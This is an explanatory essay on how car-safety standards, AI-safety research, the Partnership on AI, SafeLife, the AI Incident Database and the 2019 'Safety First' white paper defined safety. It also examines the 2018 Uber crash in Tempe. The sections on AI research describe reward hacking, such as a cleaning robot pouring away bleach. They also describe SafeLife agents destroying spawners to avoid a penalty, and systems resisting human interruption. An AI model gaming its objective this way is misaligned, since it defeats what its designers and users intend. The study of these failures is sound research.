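# How industry groups defined AI safety through automated driving: the Partnership on AI, the 2019 white paper and UL 4600

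## What safety meant to car engineers and to AI researchers before 2019

Between 2016 and 2020, three industry-backed efforts set out to define what makes an AI system safe. In 2016, large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose programmes included one on "safety-critical AI". In July 2019, eleven car and technology companies published a white paper, "Safety First for Automated Driving". In April 2020, UL, an American organisation that writes product-safety standards, issued UL 4600, a standard for judging autonomous products such as driverless cars. The white paper and UL 4600 adopted much of the vocabulary engineers had built up for ordinary cars, while AI researchers in those years used "safety" to mean something rather different.

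### Has something broken?

Car engineers take their basic terms from ISO 26262, an international standard for the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles, which the industry has used since 2011. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) summarizes its definitions. Harm is physical injury to people. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and in this standard it always comes from a malfunction. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is the absence of "unreasonable risk", meaning risk judged unacceptable in its context under "valid societal moral concepts". A car that is safe by this definition may still hurt someone. How much risk is acceptable is a moral question, and the standard sets no numerical limit.

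In the branch of engineering called functional safety, engineers assess hazards one at a time. If a memory fault in an electronic steering controller makes a car swerve, for example, the unintended steering is the hazard. On a busy motorway it becomes a hazardous event, which engineers rate on three scales: how bad the injuries would be, how often the car is in such a situation, and how well a person could still control the car. The ratings determine how much protection the design needs. Engineers call the system safe when none of the hazards leaves an unreasonable risk. Koopman and Widen point out that nothing obliges engineers to add up the risk of the whole vehicle. The method also assumes that a system is safe if it does exactly what its designers intended.

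### Is an unbroken design good enough?

That assumption does not suit a car that relies on sensors to perceive the road. An emergency-braking system can have a working camera and correct code and still miss a pedestrian against a low sun. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2019), a preliminary specification that later became the standard ISO 21448, covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It deals with the absence of unreasonable risk when nothing has broken but the design is inadequate, or when people misuse the system in a foreseeable way. One of its examples of a design limit is a function, possibly one that uses machine learning, that cannot correctly interpret its surroundings. Its example of misuse is a driver who stops paying attention while a driver-assistance system is on.

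In May 2016, a Tesla with its Autopilot engaged drove into a truck in Williston, Florida. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) reports that the system did not distinguish the truck's white side from the sky. US investigators also blamed the driver's overreliance on the automation.

Engineers check such a design in two ways. In verification, they check whether the system meets its written requirements. ISO suggests doing this through technical reviews, test cases that cover the relevant scenarios, and deliberately introducing conditions that might trigger a dangerous response. In validation, they check whether the system is safe in real use, mainly through long-term road tests and simulations. Validation is harder because it aims to reduce the number of dangerous situations that nobody has thought of yet.

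The results may go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Under ISO 26262, the argument covers only functional safety.

### What changes when the driver goes

The industry describes automation with a scale from SAE, an engineers' association. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) has six levels, from 0 to 5, and three of them matter most here.

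- At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed at the same time, while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. The trade group Alliance for Automotive Innovation, in *levels of automation*, gives the example of a traffic-jam assistant on a freeway.
- At Level 3 the system does the whole driving task in some conditions, but a human must respond when it requests help.
- At Level 4 the system has to cope even if no human responds.

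From Level 3 up, the technology is an automated driving system. The levels describe the role the design gives each party, regardless of what people actually do. SAE notes that a driver who neglects the road at Level 1 still has the role of driver.

A level of driving automation means little without an operational design domain, the conditions in which a feature is meant to work. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the examples of a feature for freeway traffic jams and another for a particular neighbourhood in good weather.

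The older scheme relied on the driver in at least two places: the controllability rating and the boundary of the operational design domain. A lane-keeping system that detects a fault in itself can switch off and sound a chime because the driver has a hand on the wheel. Without a driver, switching off is itself dangerous. Engineers also used to leave the domain boundary to human judgement, much as a pilot decides not to fly into extreme weather. Koopman and Widen argue that a driverless car must enforce the boundary itself. It may have to block a trip from starting, and it needs a safe response when an unforeseen event takes it outside its domain at short notice.

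The 2019 specification did not close this gap. ISO wrote it for emergency-braking systems and for Levels 1 and 2, and acknowledged that higher levels might need additional measures. That July, *Companies look to define safety guidelines for self-driving cars*, an Axios article, reported that experts thought the specification would not go far enough once the driver was no longer responsible. ISO (2022) later extended the scope to every level.

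### What AI researchers meant by safety

In June 2016, six researchers at Google Brain, Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which became a standard list of problems. The paper defines an accident as a case where a designer had an objective in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. Its running example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

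The first problem is side effects. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across the room will probably knock over a vase in its way, because the reward doesn't account for the vase. A designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but not for every possible kind of damage. One general remedy is to penalise any change, measured as the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the room's present and initial states. But the robot would then resist all change, including changes that people make. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked had the robot done nothing, though "nothing" is hard to define for a robot carrying a heavy box.

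Reward hacking occurs when a system scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of its task. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes. If a designer rewards the robot for using bleach because good cleaning tends to use a lot of it, the robot can pour bleach down the drain.

Distributional shift is the problem closest to a car engineer's concerns. A model learns from data with one distribution and then works in a world with another. It may become less accurate and, worse, stay just as confident. Amodei and colleagues want a model that often performs well on the new distribution and detects when it is performing badly, so that it can act conservatively or ask a human. Their two remaining problems are how to supervise a system when its work takes a lot of effort to check, and how to let it learn by trial and error without causing disasters.

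The list reflected a longer-term worry that a system far more capable than people might pursue a goal its makers had specified wrongly. The Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had studied this worry for years. The general problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend and value is now called alignment. Amodei and colleagues thought that talk of superintelligence could become needlessly speculative, and they preferred problems that researchers could study through experiments on existing systems. They expected the same problems to matter more as systems grew more capable.

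Functional safety treats a faithful implementation of the design as safe, whereas AI researchers studied failures that can occur even when the design is implemented faithfully, such as side effects and reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues write that these failures would persist "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". The 2019 ISO specification falls between the two views because it covers flaws in the design itself, but only those involving sensors and road scenes, not what a system has learned to pursue. The two fields had little contact. Amodei and colleagues mention the engineers who work on the safety of physical systems and praise their formal verification of the US aircraft collision-avoidance system, but observe that this work had hardly touched modern machine learning. On the automotive side, Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2020), in *Organization of machine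 learning based product development*, found that ISO 26262 did not cover the specific properties of machine learning, such as what a training dataset must contain.

### The death in Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, which was still in development. Uber designed the system for Level 4 automation on routes it had mapped in advance, at up to 45 mph, by day or night, and in most weather. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental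 Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away. The NTSB used Uber's data to reconstruct how the software classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
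| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Most of this resulted from two design decisions. Uber's engineers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The software also discarded an object's earlier positions each time it reclassified the object, so it repeatedly treated the object as if it had no history of movement.

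A third decision removed the last chance to brake. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so when avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the software waited one second without warning the operator. If the permitted braking could not prevent the collision after that second, the car would sound an alert and slow gradually rather than brake hard to reduce the impact. In this crash, the second ended 0.2 seconds before the impact. Volvo's own emergency braking was off because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes could not prioritize commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variants of the woman's walk with its system on. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, compared with 39 mph in the real crash.

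The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and avoid the collision. It also called her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency". People are poor at watching for a machine's failures, and they get worse as the machine fails less often.

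Uber had done little about that. It had no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. About five months earlier, it had cut the crew from two operators to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. The training course included drills with jaywalking dummies, so the company knew of the danger, but its software did not account for jaywalkers.

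### Which idea of safety would have caught what

Functional safety alone would have caught almost none of the problems behind the Uber crash, because the driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip and braked late, as Uber's engineers had designed it to. The approach behind ISO 21448 fits the crash far better. The system's failure to account for jaywalkers was a gap in the requirements, its discarding of tracking history was a performance limit, and an operator who stops watching is foreseeable misuse. But ISO published its specification ten months after the crash and aimed it at lower levels of automation than Uber's.

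Distributional shift is the problem on the AI researchers' list that best fits the case. A label that keeps changing for four seconds is a usable sign that a perception system is facing input it can't handle reliably, and a system of the kind Amodei and colleagues wanted would have slowed down. The fit is loose, though, because engineers had deliberately left jaywalkers out of the design, so unfamiliar data was not the whole problem. Reward hacking does not apply, since nothing in the findings suggests that the software exploited a flaw in its objective.

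Raji and Dobbe try two more of the researchers' categories. Testing an unfinished car among the public is clearly unsafe exploration, and the distracted operator looks like a case of "absent supervision". They conclude that neither category captures the main problem, because Uber had the means to supervise its operators and seldom used them. Their reading is fair, but they overstate the official finding when they give Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as the cause. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It traced three contributing factors to Uber's safety culture: poor risk assessment, weak oversight and a failure to address operators' complacency. The other contributing factors it listed were the pedestrian's impaired crossing and Arizona's lax supervision of testing.

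The NTSB drew on aviation to address the company's failings, recommending that Uber complete a safety management system, a company-wide routine for finding risks, controlling them and checking that the controls work. It also wanted the federal road-safety regulator to require and evaluate safety reports from anyone testing automated cars on public roads. Those reports were voluntary at the time. Sixteen developers had filed one, while 62 held permits to test in California alone.

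## The Partnership on AI and "safety-critical AI", from 2016

AI researchers at large technology companies set up the Partnership on AI in late 2016, and no carmaker was among the founders. The Partnership's *About Us* page names the companies as Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google with its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM, and Microsoft, though Apple joined in early 2017, at about the time that six people from nonprofits joined the board. In May 2017 another twenty-two organisations became members. The Partnership's announcement, which eBay republished as *Partnership on AI Strengthens its Network of Partners and Announce First Initiatives*, lists Intel, Sony and the consultancy McKinsey among the new company members. The Future of Humanity Institute also joined. Its researchers had co-written papers on how to keep a learning system from avoiding or interfering with human interruption, so the membership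 included people who worked on alignment as well as companies that sold products.

The Partnership organised its agenda into "thematic pillars". The news site Xconomy counted seven in an article that the Centre for Internet and Society reprinted as *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course*. Xconomy thought several were close to the principles that AI researchers had agreed earlier that year at a conference in Asilomar, California. The Partnership's own page later listed six: "Safety-Critical AI" first, then pillars on fairness, labour, collaboration between people and AI, social influence and social good.

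### The pillar and the charter

In its first pillar, the Partnership wrote that AI could improve quality and cut costs in areas such as healthcare and transportation, and could prevent thousands of needless deaths. But it said that AI tools that supplement or replace human decisions must be "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with the ethics and preferences" of the people their actions influence. The Partnership promised studies and best practices for such uses.

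This requirement is much wider than the one car engineers work with. ISO 26262 counts only physical injury as harm, so a car that never hurt anyone but often took people to the wrong address would meet that standard but fail the pillar's requirement, because it would ignore its passengers' preferences. The pillar's wording also covers pedestrians, who are influenced by a driverless car without having chosen to use one. But the pillar provides no way to tell whether a system meets the requirement. It has no scale for rating hazards, no level of acceptable risk, and no guidance for when a passenger in a hurry and a pedestrian at the kerb want different things.

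A working group was supposed to fill in the detail. It first met on 24 May 2018 at Microsoft in San Francisco, about two months after the Tempe crash. Its co-chairs were Peter Eckersley, chief computer scientist at the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, and Ashish Kapoor, a principal researcher at Microsoft. The Partnership on AI's launch notice, *"Safety-Critical AI" Working Group launches in San Francisco*, mentions neither the crash nor driving. It lists some possible projects: a toolkit for engineers who design safety-critical systems, an assessment of existing systems to find best practices, and a push for more open-source collaboration.

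Within months the Partnership published charters for its first three working groups, which by then had more than 150 participants in total, according to the Partnership on AI's *Working Group Charters*. The safety group's charter, *Safety-Critical AI*, consists largely of questions. The group asked who defines what it means for a technology to be safe, how the creators of a system choose the constraints and values they build into it, and how much say users and regulators should have. It also asked what measurements would be enough to show that a system is safe, and what part "safety factors, training, certification, or similar tools" should play. A safety factor is a margin that engineers build in, such as using a cable that can hold several times the expected load. In certification, an outside body checks a product against a standard and vouches for it. Both come from older branches of engineering,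 and the group hoped to learn how far good practice in one field carries over to another.

The charter splits safety into an urgent short-term question and a longer-term one. The short-term question is how systems in medicine, transportation, engineering and computer security can behave safely in uncertain and possibly hostile surroundings. The longer-term question is about technologies that become more capable across many domains, and it includes the requirement that AI align with people's ethics and needs. The pillar had applied that requirement to any tool that takes over human decisions today.

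This may only reflect how a committee arranged its sentences, and the question of which values to build in applies to present systems too. Still, a car engineer could agree with the short-term half on its own, and the automated-driving documents of 2019 and 2020 mostly left out the questions about values.

The group also listed things it might produce, including best practices, datasets, benchmarks, contests and risk models, but not a standard. The Partnership on AI's *Safety Critical AI*, a later summary of the programme, lists three main results: a test environment called SafeLife, support for a database of AI failures, and norms for publishing research. It does not list the engineers' toolkit or the assessment of existing systems.

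### SafeLife

In December 2019, the Partnership released SafeLife, a test for reinforcement learning, in which a program (the "agent") learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), who both worked at the Partnership by then, set out to measure side effects, one of the problems in the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues. Earlier tests of side effects mostly used small, hand-built puzzles, which an agent could memorize. Wainwright and Eckersley wanted a world that generates new levels endlessly and in which a small action can have large consequences.

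They took the physics from Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical game played on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive. A living cell with fewer than two or more than three living neighbours dies. All other cells stay as they are. Some patterns stay the same under these rules, some oscillate and some spread across the grid, and one extra live cell in the wrong place can make a stable pattern collapse.

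The agent moves around this grid one cell at a time, and can create or destroy a dot in a neighbouring cell. It earns three points for each dot it adds to a blue goal cell and one point for each red dot it removes, and loses those points if the change is undone. The reward for a step is *V*(*s*ₜ₊₁) − *V*(*s*ₜ), where *V*(*s*) is the point value of a board *s*. The agent earns one more point for reaching the exit.

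The board also contains green patterns, which are worth no points. They are fragile and often lie right next to the goals, so a careless agent destroys them. Penalizing an agent for each green dot it disturbs would easily train it to leave them alone, but Wainwright and Eckersley ruled that out as cheating, since no designer can list every kind of damage in advance. SafeLife therefore tests whether an agent avoids damage that nobody specified, unlike functional safety, in which engineers protect against the hazards they have listed.

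#### How the scoring works

SafeLife scores an agent by comparing the board it leaves behind with the board that would have resulted after the same number of steps if the agent had done nothing. Some levels contain "spawners", cells that produce new dots at random, so a single snapshot of each board would be a poor basis for comparison. The program instead lets both boards keep running and samples 1,000 states from each. For every cell *x* and dot type α, it calculates the density ρ_α(*x*), the fraction of those states in which *x* holds a dot of type α.

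It then calculates the "earth mover's distance" between the two sets of densities. The name comes from piles of earth: the distance is the least work that would turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount moved times the cost of moving it. In SafeLife the cost is

*d* = tanh(*n* / 5),

where *n* is the number of squares moved, counted along rows and columns. Shifting a dot by one square costs about 0.20 and shifting it by five squares costs 0.76. The cost never exceeds 1, which is also the price of creating or destroying a dot. So a small nudge counts for little, and wiping out a pattern counts in full. An agent with no side effects scores zero on a board without random elements.

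Wainwright and Eckersley use a car to show why the choice of comparison matters. Suppose a driving agent measures its side effects against what would have happened had it stopped acting one moment ago. It may then rate letting go of the wheel and causing an accident as the least disruptive course. Automotive engineers had already faced a form of this problem, because a driverless car cannot make itself safe simply by switching off.

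#### What the agents did

Wainwright and Eckersley trained their agents with proximal policy optimization, a widely used algorithm that changes an agent's behaviour in small steps towards whatever has earned more reward. Some agents learned from points alone. Others also lost λ from their reward for each cell that they or anything else changed from its state at the start of the level, and regained it if the cell returned to that state. Both researchers knew this measure was crude, but it doesn't require the agent to simulate what would have happened in its absence.

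They tested each agent ten times on each of 100 fixed levels per task. The table gives average results for three of the tasks. Performance and damage are fractions of the maximum possible on each level. An attempt ended after about 1,000 steps if the agent had not finished.

| Task | Penalty λ | Performance | Steps | Damage to green | Damage to yellow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build patterns, static board | 0 | 0.48 | 499 | 0.35 | – |
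| | 1.0 | 0.42 | 773 | 0.21 | – |
| | 2.0 | 0.27 | 978 | 0.13 | – |
| Remove patterns, static board | 0 | 0.76 | 69 | 0.27 | – |
| | 1.0 | 0.70 | 153 | 0.19 | – |
| | 2.0 | 0.53 | 562 | 0.10 | – |
| Remove patterns, board with spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 131 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| | 0.5 | 0.70 | 988 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| | 1.5 | 0.01 | 1,001 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Wainwright and Eckersley call the agents "performant but not safe". The first half of that is truer of removing patterns than of building them, where the agents got less than half of the available points. The second half holds throughout. An agent trained on points alone removed about three quarters of the red dots in 69 steps, and did roughly as much damage as if it had wiped out a quarter of the green ones. During training, side effects fell by 30 to 50 percent early on, as the agents learned to concentrate on their goals. After that the agents kept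 getting better at the task without getting any safer. (The averages hide a lot of variation: the standard deviation of the damage scores is about 0.2.)

The penalty helped on static boards. With λ at 1.0, the building agent did 40 percent less damage and lost only a little performance, though it took longer. With larger penalties, agents tended to wander until time ran out.

On boards with spawners, the penalty increased the damage to yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91. Spawners produce these patterns at random, and the patterns score about 0.1 even if nobody touches them. The penalty applied to each new yellow dot, so the agent learned to destroy the spawners. In another task, the agent only had to reach the exit. Agents without a penalty reached it 64 percent of the time. A penalty of just 0.1 cut that to 6.7 percent and barely changed the damage to green patterns.

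Amodei and colleagues had predicted this resistance to all change. A car trained in the same way would have an incentive to stop the traffic around it.

 

SafeLife's world has no people or injuries, however, and a perfect score would not show whether a car is fit for the road. In October, Wainwright (*Introducing the SafeLife Leaderboard*, 2020) opened a public contest in which people could also play the test levels. No AI system came close to the human scores at that time.

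### The AI Incident Database

The programme's second result was a database modelled on one used in aviation. Sean McGregor, a machine-learning engineer, represented the XPRIZE Foundation, a nonprofit member of the Partnership. In written comments to the technology blog TechTalks, which The Next Web (2021) published, he said that he had committed at a Partnership meeting to building "AI's version of the aviation database". The AI database opened to the public in November 2020.

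In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, McGregor (2020) describes a database of AI incidents modeled partly on aviation practice. In aviation, an accident involves loss of life or substantial damage, while an incident is an event that substantially raises the risk of an accident. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but it becomes an accident if it burns someone. Experts investigate both and file their findings in a shared database. McGregor credits this practice with part of the 81-fold fall in air deaths per passenger mile between 1970 and 2019. His other model was a public list of more than 141,000 computer-security flaws, each with a standard number. Each AI incident likewise gets a number, and editors attach all the reports about the incident to it. *Cataloging AI Gone Wrong* reports that the AI database held 1,174 articles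 on 77 incidents near launch.

One of McGregor's imagined users is an engineer working on a self-driving car. She looks through the database and finds incident 36, in which a camera system in China publicly shamed a woman for jaywalking after it detected her photograph on the side of a bus. The engineer learns from this to include pictures of people in her safety tests.

Car crashes were prominent in the AI Incident Database from the start. The launch post, the Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*, gives the pedestrian death of 2018 as one of three examples of dire consequences. Incident 8 covers Uber's test cars running red lights in San Francisco, and incident 20 collects crashes of Teslas on Autopilot. But driving never made up most of the collection. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology classified an early batch of 100 incidents, and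 the database's *CSETv0* page shows nine tagged "autonomous driving". Thirteen came from transport and storage, compared with 26 from information and communication.

The mix of incidents has since moved further from aviation's. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 148 incidents that editors added from May to July 2026. Scams and impersonation were the largest group, with 27. Another 18 involved machines in the physical world, and at least nine of those involved robotaxis, including a Waymo car that reportedly entered a flooded road in San Antonio and was swept into a waterway. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classes 51 percent of the database's incidents as intentional. Aviation investigators mostly study accidents, so their methods are less useful against fraud in which the software works as intended.

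None of these counts measures how often AI causes harm. Atherton warns that they partly reflect what the editors chose to research. A large cluster from Kosovo, for example, appeared because he had searched local news there. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that more incidents were recorded in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024, and the same caution applies to that growth.

The databases also differ in the quality of their evidence. Aviation databases, as *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out, rest on extensive investigations by specialist teams. The AI database relies mainly on press reports. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB could work from Uber's own data, which a reporter at the scene would not have had. An engineer who searches the AI database can learn that a kind of failure has happened, but often not why.

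The Responsible AI Collaborative (2022), a separate nonprofit, now runs the database in place of the Partnership. It was hiring its founding staff by March 2022. The AI Incident Database's *About* page credits the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of UL's research arm, with "substantial support".

### Research papers and foundation models

From 2021 the programme turned to AI that is not tied to a particular vehicle or machine. That year the Partnership published *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, with six recommendations for anticipating harm before researchers publish their work. *Nature Machine Intelligence* endorsed them in an editorial, and Meta cited the document when it released its language model OPT-175B. The Partnership was asking for care before anyone knows what the product will be, whereas a car standard applies once there is a product to assess.

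In October 2023 the Partnership on AI announced guidance on deploying foundation models, which are trained on large datasets for a wide variety of uses. It released the guidance for public comment at a forum in London, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. In the announcement, *The AI Community Must Align on Safety*, the Partnership asked whether technical standards could still play the same role in testing and certification, given the pace of development. The question echoed its 2018 charter.

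The Partnership on AI's *2024 Annual Report* describes a workshop with the software platform GitHub, where more than 50 experts discussed safeguards for openly available models and who should be responsible for them. The Partnership also compared the documentation requirements in eight policy frameworks. Its *Workstream* page shows that by 2026 it had a research area called simply "AI Safety" and others on labour, human connection, business use and public policy, but none on transport.

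### Who pays and who decides

Companies supplied 80 percent of the Partnership's funding in 2024, and philanthropy supplied 14 percent. Company members pay dues, which Wired's *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* (2020) estimated from a projected annual revenue of $8.1 million and 23 company members. If dues made up all of that revenue, they would average about $350,000 a year per company. An obvious criticism of a body like this is that it will serve the companies that pay for it, perhaps by giving them a respectable reason to put off regulation.

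The Partnership replies that its board is balanced between companies and independent members, and that it does not lobby. The directors who joined in 2024 came from the American Civil Liberties Union, the Ford Foundation and two universities, as well as from Microsoft and the bank Capital One. The independent directors are a limited check on the companies, because they can outvote a company but cannot replace its dues if it leaves.

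The incident database is better evidence of the Partnership's independence. In the early batch of 100 incidents, 18 involved systems developed by Google, six by Amazon and four by Facebook, all of them founders of the Partnership. If the Partnership had existed only to protect these companies, it probably would not have sponsored the list.

McGregor describes a different problem, which he saw from inside the Partnership. In 2018 Google launched a dataset and a competition meant to reduce bias in image recognition, and the Partnership's fairness group considered endorsing it. Members could not agree on whether anyone should be improving computer vision for use on people at all, so the group did not endorse it, and no side got its way. McGregor concludes that a board divided between companies and civil society finds it hard to issue prescriptive norms, and he calls such debates both a great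 weakness of the Partnership and its greatest asset. He allowed for the same kind of disagreement in the database, where each member can add its own classification and nobody supplies an official analysis.

His account fits the Partnership's output better than the cruder charge of corporate capture. Companies can use or ignore a benchmark, a database or a set of recommendations. This still favours the companies, since they can carry on as before whenever the members fail to agree on a rule.

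### How much of this was about driving

The Partnership used transport as an example in its "safety-critical AI" pillar, its charter and its database, but its main safety work was on other subjects. It has published no standard for automated driving, and none of the programme's three main results is specifically about cars.

The Partnership on AI's closest work to a driving project came from its pillar on collaboration between people and AI. The Partnership's *Human-AI Collaboration Framework and Case Studies* (2019) consists of 36 questions about how people and an AI system work together, with seven worked examples. Samsung engineer In Kwon Choi wrote the example on autonomous vehicles. Choi rated the consequences of failure as high and noted that nobody had fully settled how safe such a car must be.

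Other answers are harder to accept. Choi wrote "No" when asked whether the system often produces false positives or false negatives, although false alarms had been a serious worry at Uber. Choi also confined the case to the car and its passengers, which leaves pedestrians as possible third parties. The Partnership did not prescribe correct answers and expected people to disagree, so designers could use the questionnaire to start a discussion but not to show that a car was safe.

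The Partnership is linked to the driving documents through its members, who included Intel and Baidu, two of the white paper's eleven authors. Intel had belonged since 2017 and was still a partner in 2024, when the list of partners included no carmaker. Baidu, the Chinese search company, joined in October 2018, and the Partnership on AI (2018) mentioned its autonomous-driving business when welcoming it. Baidu left in 2020. IndiaAI reported that the company cited financial constraints, though its revenue the year before had been $15.4 billion, and Wired put the departure in the context of tension between the United States and China.

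UL announced on 15 May 2019 that it had also joined the Partnership (Underwriters Laboratories, 2019). It said it was particularly interested in the safety-critical group and was already drafting UL 4600 with other collaborators. Seven weeks later, Intel, Baidu and nine other companies published the white paper.

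## The July 2019 white paper: from twelve principles to a vehicle design

The other nine companies were the carmakers Audi, BMW, Daimler, Fiat Chrysler and Volkswagen, the parts suppliers Aptiv and Continental, the chipmaker Infineon and the mapping company HERE. Sixty of their safety specialists wrote the paper, starting in autumn 2018, according to a slide presentation with the same title, *Safety First for Automated Driving* (2019).

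*Safety First for Automated Driving* (Wood, Robbel and colleagues, 2019) describes how to design and test automated driving systems at Levels 3 and 4. Its goal is a "positive risk balance", meaning that automated vehicles cause less harm overall than the average human driver. It works down from that goal to principles, then to abilities the car needs, then to parts such as sensors and software, and finally to a diagram that connects the parts. Engineers call such links traceability. If the chain is complete, an engineer can find out why the car has a particular radar unit, or find every part that serves a given principle.

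### Who signed, and what they promised

In the companies' joint press release, Bernhard Ederer of BMW (2019) called the eleven "the broadest representation across the industry". VentureBeat listed the missing companies: Waymo, Cruise, Tesla, Zoox, Aurora, Pony.ai, Nvidia and Yandex. Waymo already had a commercial taxi service with more than 1,000 riders and more than 600 cars. A spokesperson for the eleven replied that the paper had been "equally open" to anyone who asked to take part. The paper still represents carmakers and their suppliers better than the companies closest to running driverless cars.

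Wood and colleagues state that the paper creates no minimum or maximum requirement and that each company may deviate from it in any way. If a sentence seems to conflict with this, the non-binding reading prevails. The copyright page also disclaims any warranty that the contents are fit for a particular purpose. So although many of the principles use the word "shall", a signatory could have ignored all of them without breaking a commitment.

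Jack Weast, who led automated-vehicle standards at Intel, told Axios that the paper was "an excellent starting point" for discussion rather than a proposed standard. He also criticized companies that treat safety as proprietary and expect the public to trust them. The eleven companies eventually wanted a standard, and in September 2019 they applied to turn the paper into an ISO technical report.

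### The twelve principles

Wood and colleagues compiled the principles from six earlier publications, which they say came mainly from public authorities or consumer associations. Five came from public bodies: draft principles from a United Nations working group, the NTSB's report on the 2016 Tesla crash in Florida, a US government study of crash causes, a German ethics commission's report, and the German Road Traffic Act. The sixth came from British insurers rather than a consumer association.

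Four of the principles are about the person in the car.

- *User responsibility*: users must be alert enough to take over, and must know which tasks are still theirs and which mode the car is in.
- *Vehicle operator-initiated handover*: switching the system on or off must take a deliberate action.
- *Vehicle-initiated handover*: a request to take over must be clear and manageable. If the driver doesn't comply, the car must carry out a manoeuvre that minimizes risk.
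- *Interdependency between the vehicle operator and the automated driving system*: a safety evaluation must include the effects of automation on the driver, even those that appear just after the automated part of the trip ends.

Another five are about how the car drives.

- *Safe operation*: losing a component must not create a dangerous situation.
- *Operational design domain*: the system must react when it reaches its limits, and must handle the situations that are typical within them.
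- *Behaviour in traffic*: the car must take account of traffic rules and be predictable to others on the road.
- *Security*: the company must protect the system from attack.
- *Safe layer*: the system must recognize its limits and reduce the risk, above all when it cannot safely hand over to a person.

The last three principles are *safety assessment* (verification and validation), *data recording* when an incident occurs, and *passive safety*, which includes protecting a passenger who has turned the seat around.

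The principles contain no numbers. For example, a driver must have a "sufficient time frame" to take over, but Wood and colleagues do not specify how many seconds. The lack of numbers probably made it easier for eleven competitors to agree on the principles and for others to borrow them. SAE (2021) later used the white paper as one of several sources for a harmonized set of safety principles.

### From principles to thirteen capabilities

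Wood and colleagues turn the principles into engineering requirements by combining them with three fields that they call dependability domains. Two of these are functional safety and the safety of the intended functionality. For the safety of the intended functionality, they themselves extend the method of the 2019 ISO specification to Levels 3 and 4.

The third domain, cybersecurity, differs from the others because it deals with deliberate attacks. A checksum, a short number calculated from a message, can reveal that electrical noise has corrupted a sensor reading, but not that an attacker has changed the reading and recalculated the checksum. The domains can also conflict. Falling back to a simpler mode is a good response to a fault, but it may help an attacker who can trigger the fallback on purpose.

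The result is a list of thirteen capabilities.

| Code | What the system must be able to do |
| --- | --- |
| FS_1 | Determine its location |
| FS_2 | Perceive relevant objects nearby |
| FS_3 | Predict what those objects will do |
| FS_4 | Make a collision-free and lawful driving plan |
| FS_5 | Carry out the plan |
| FS_6 | Communicate with other road users |
| FS_7 | Detect when it falls short of its normal performance |
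| FD_1 | Keep the vehicle controllable for its operator |
| FD_2 | Detect when the degraded mode is unavailable |
| FD_3 | Change modes safely and keep the operator aware of the current mode |
| FD_4 | React to failures or poor performance by switching to a degraded mode |
| FD_5 | Reduce its performance when failures occur |
| FD_6 | Drive in the degraded mode within tighter limits |

FS stands for "fail-safe" and FD for "fail-degraded". The car may lose a fail-safe capability, either because the loss hardly affects safety or because a fail-degraded capability makes up for it. A fail-degraded capability has to keep working at some minimum level after a failure until the system can be switched off safely. Seeing other cars counts as fail-safe because, under FD_6, a car that loses its full view of the road still has to drive with a reduced one.

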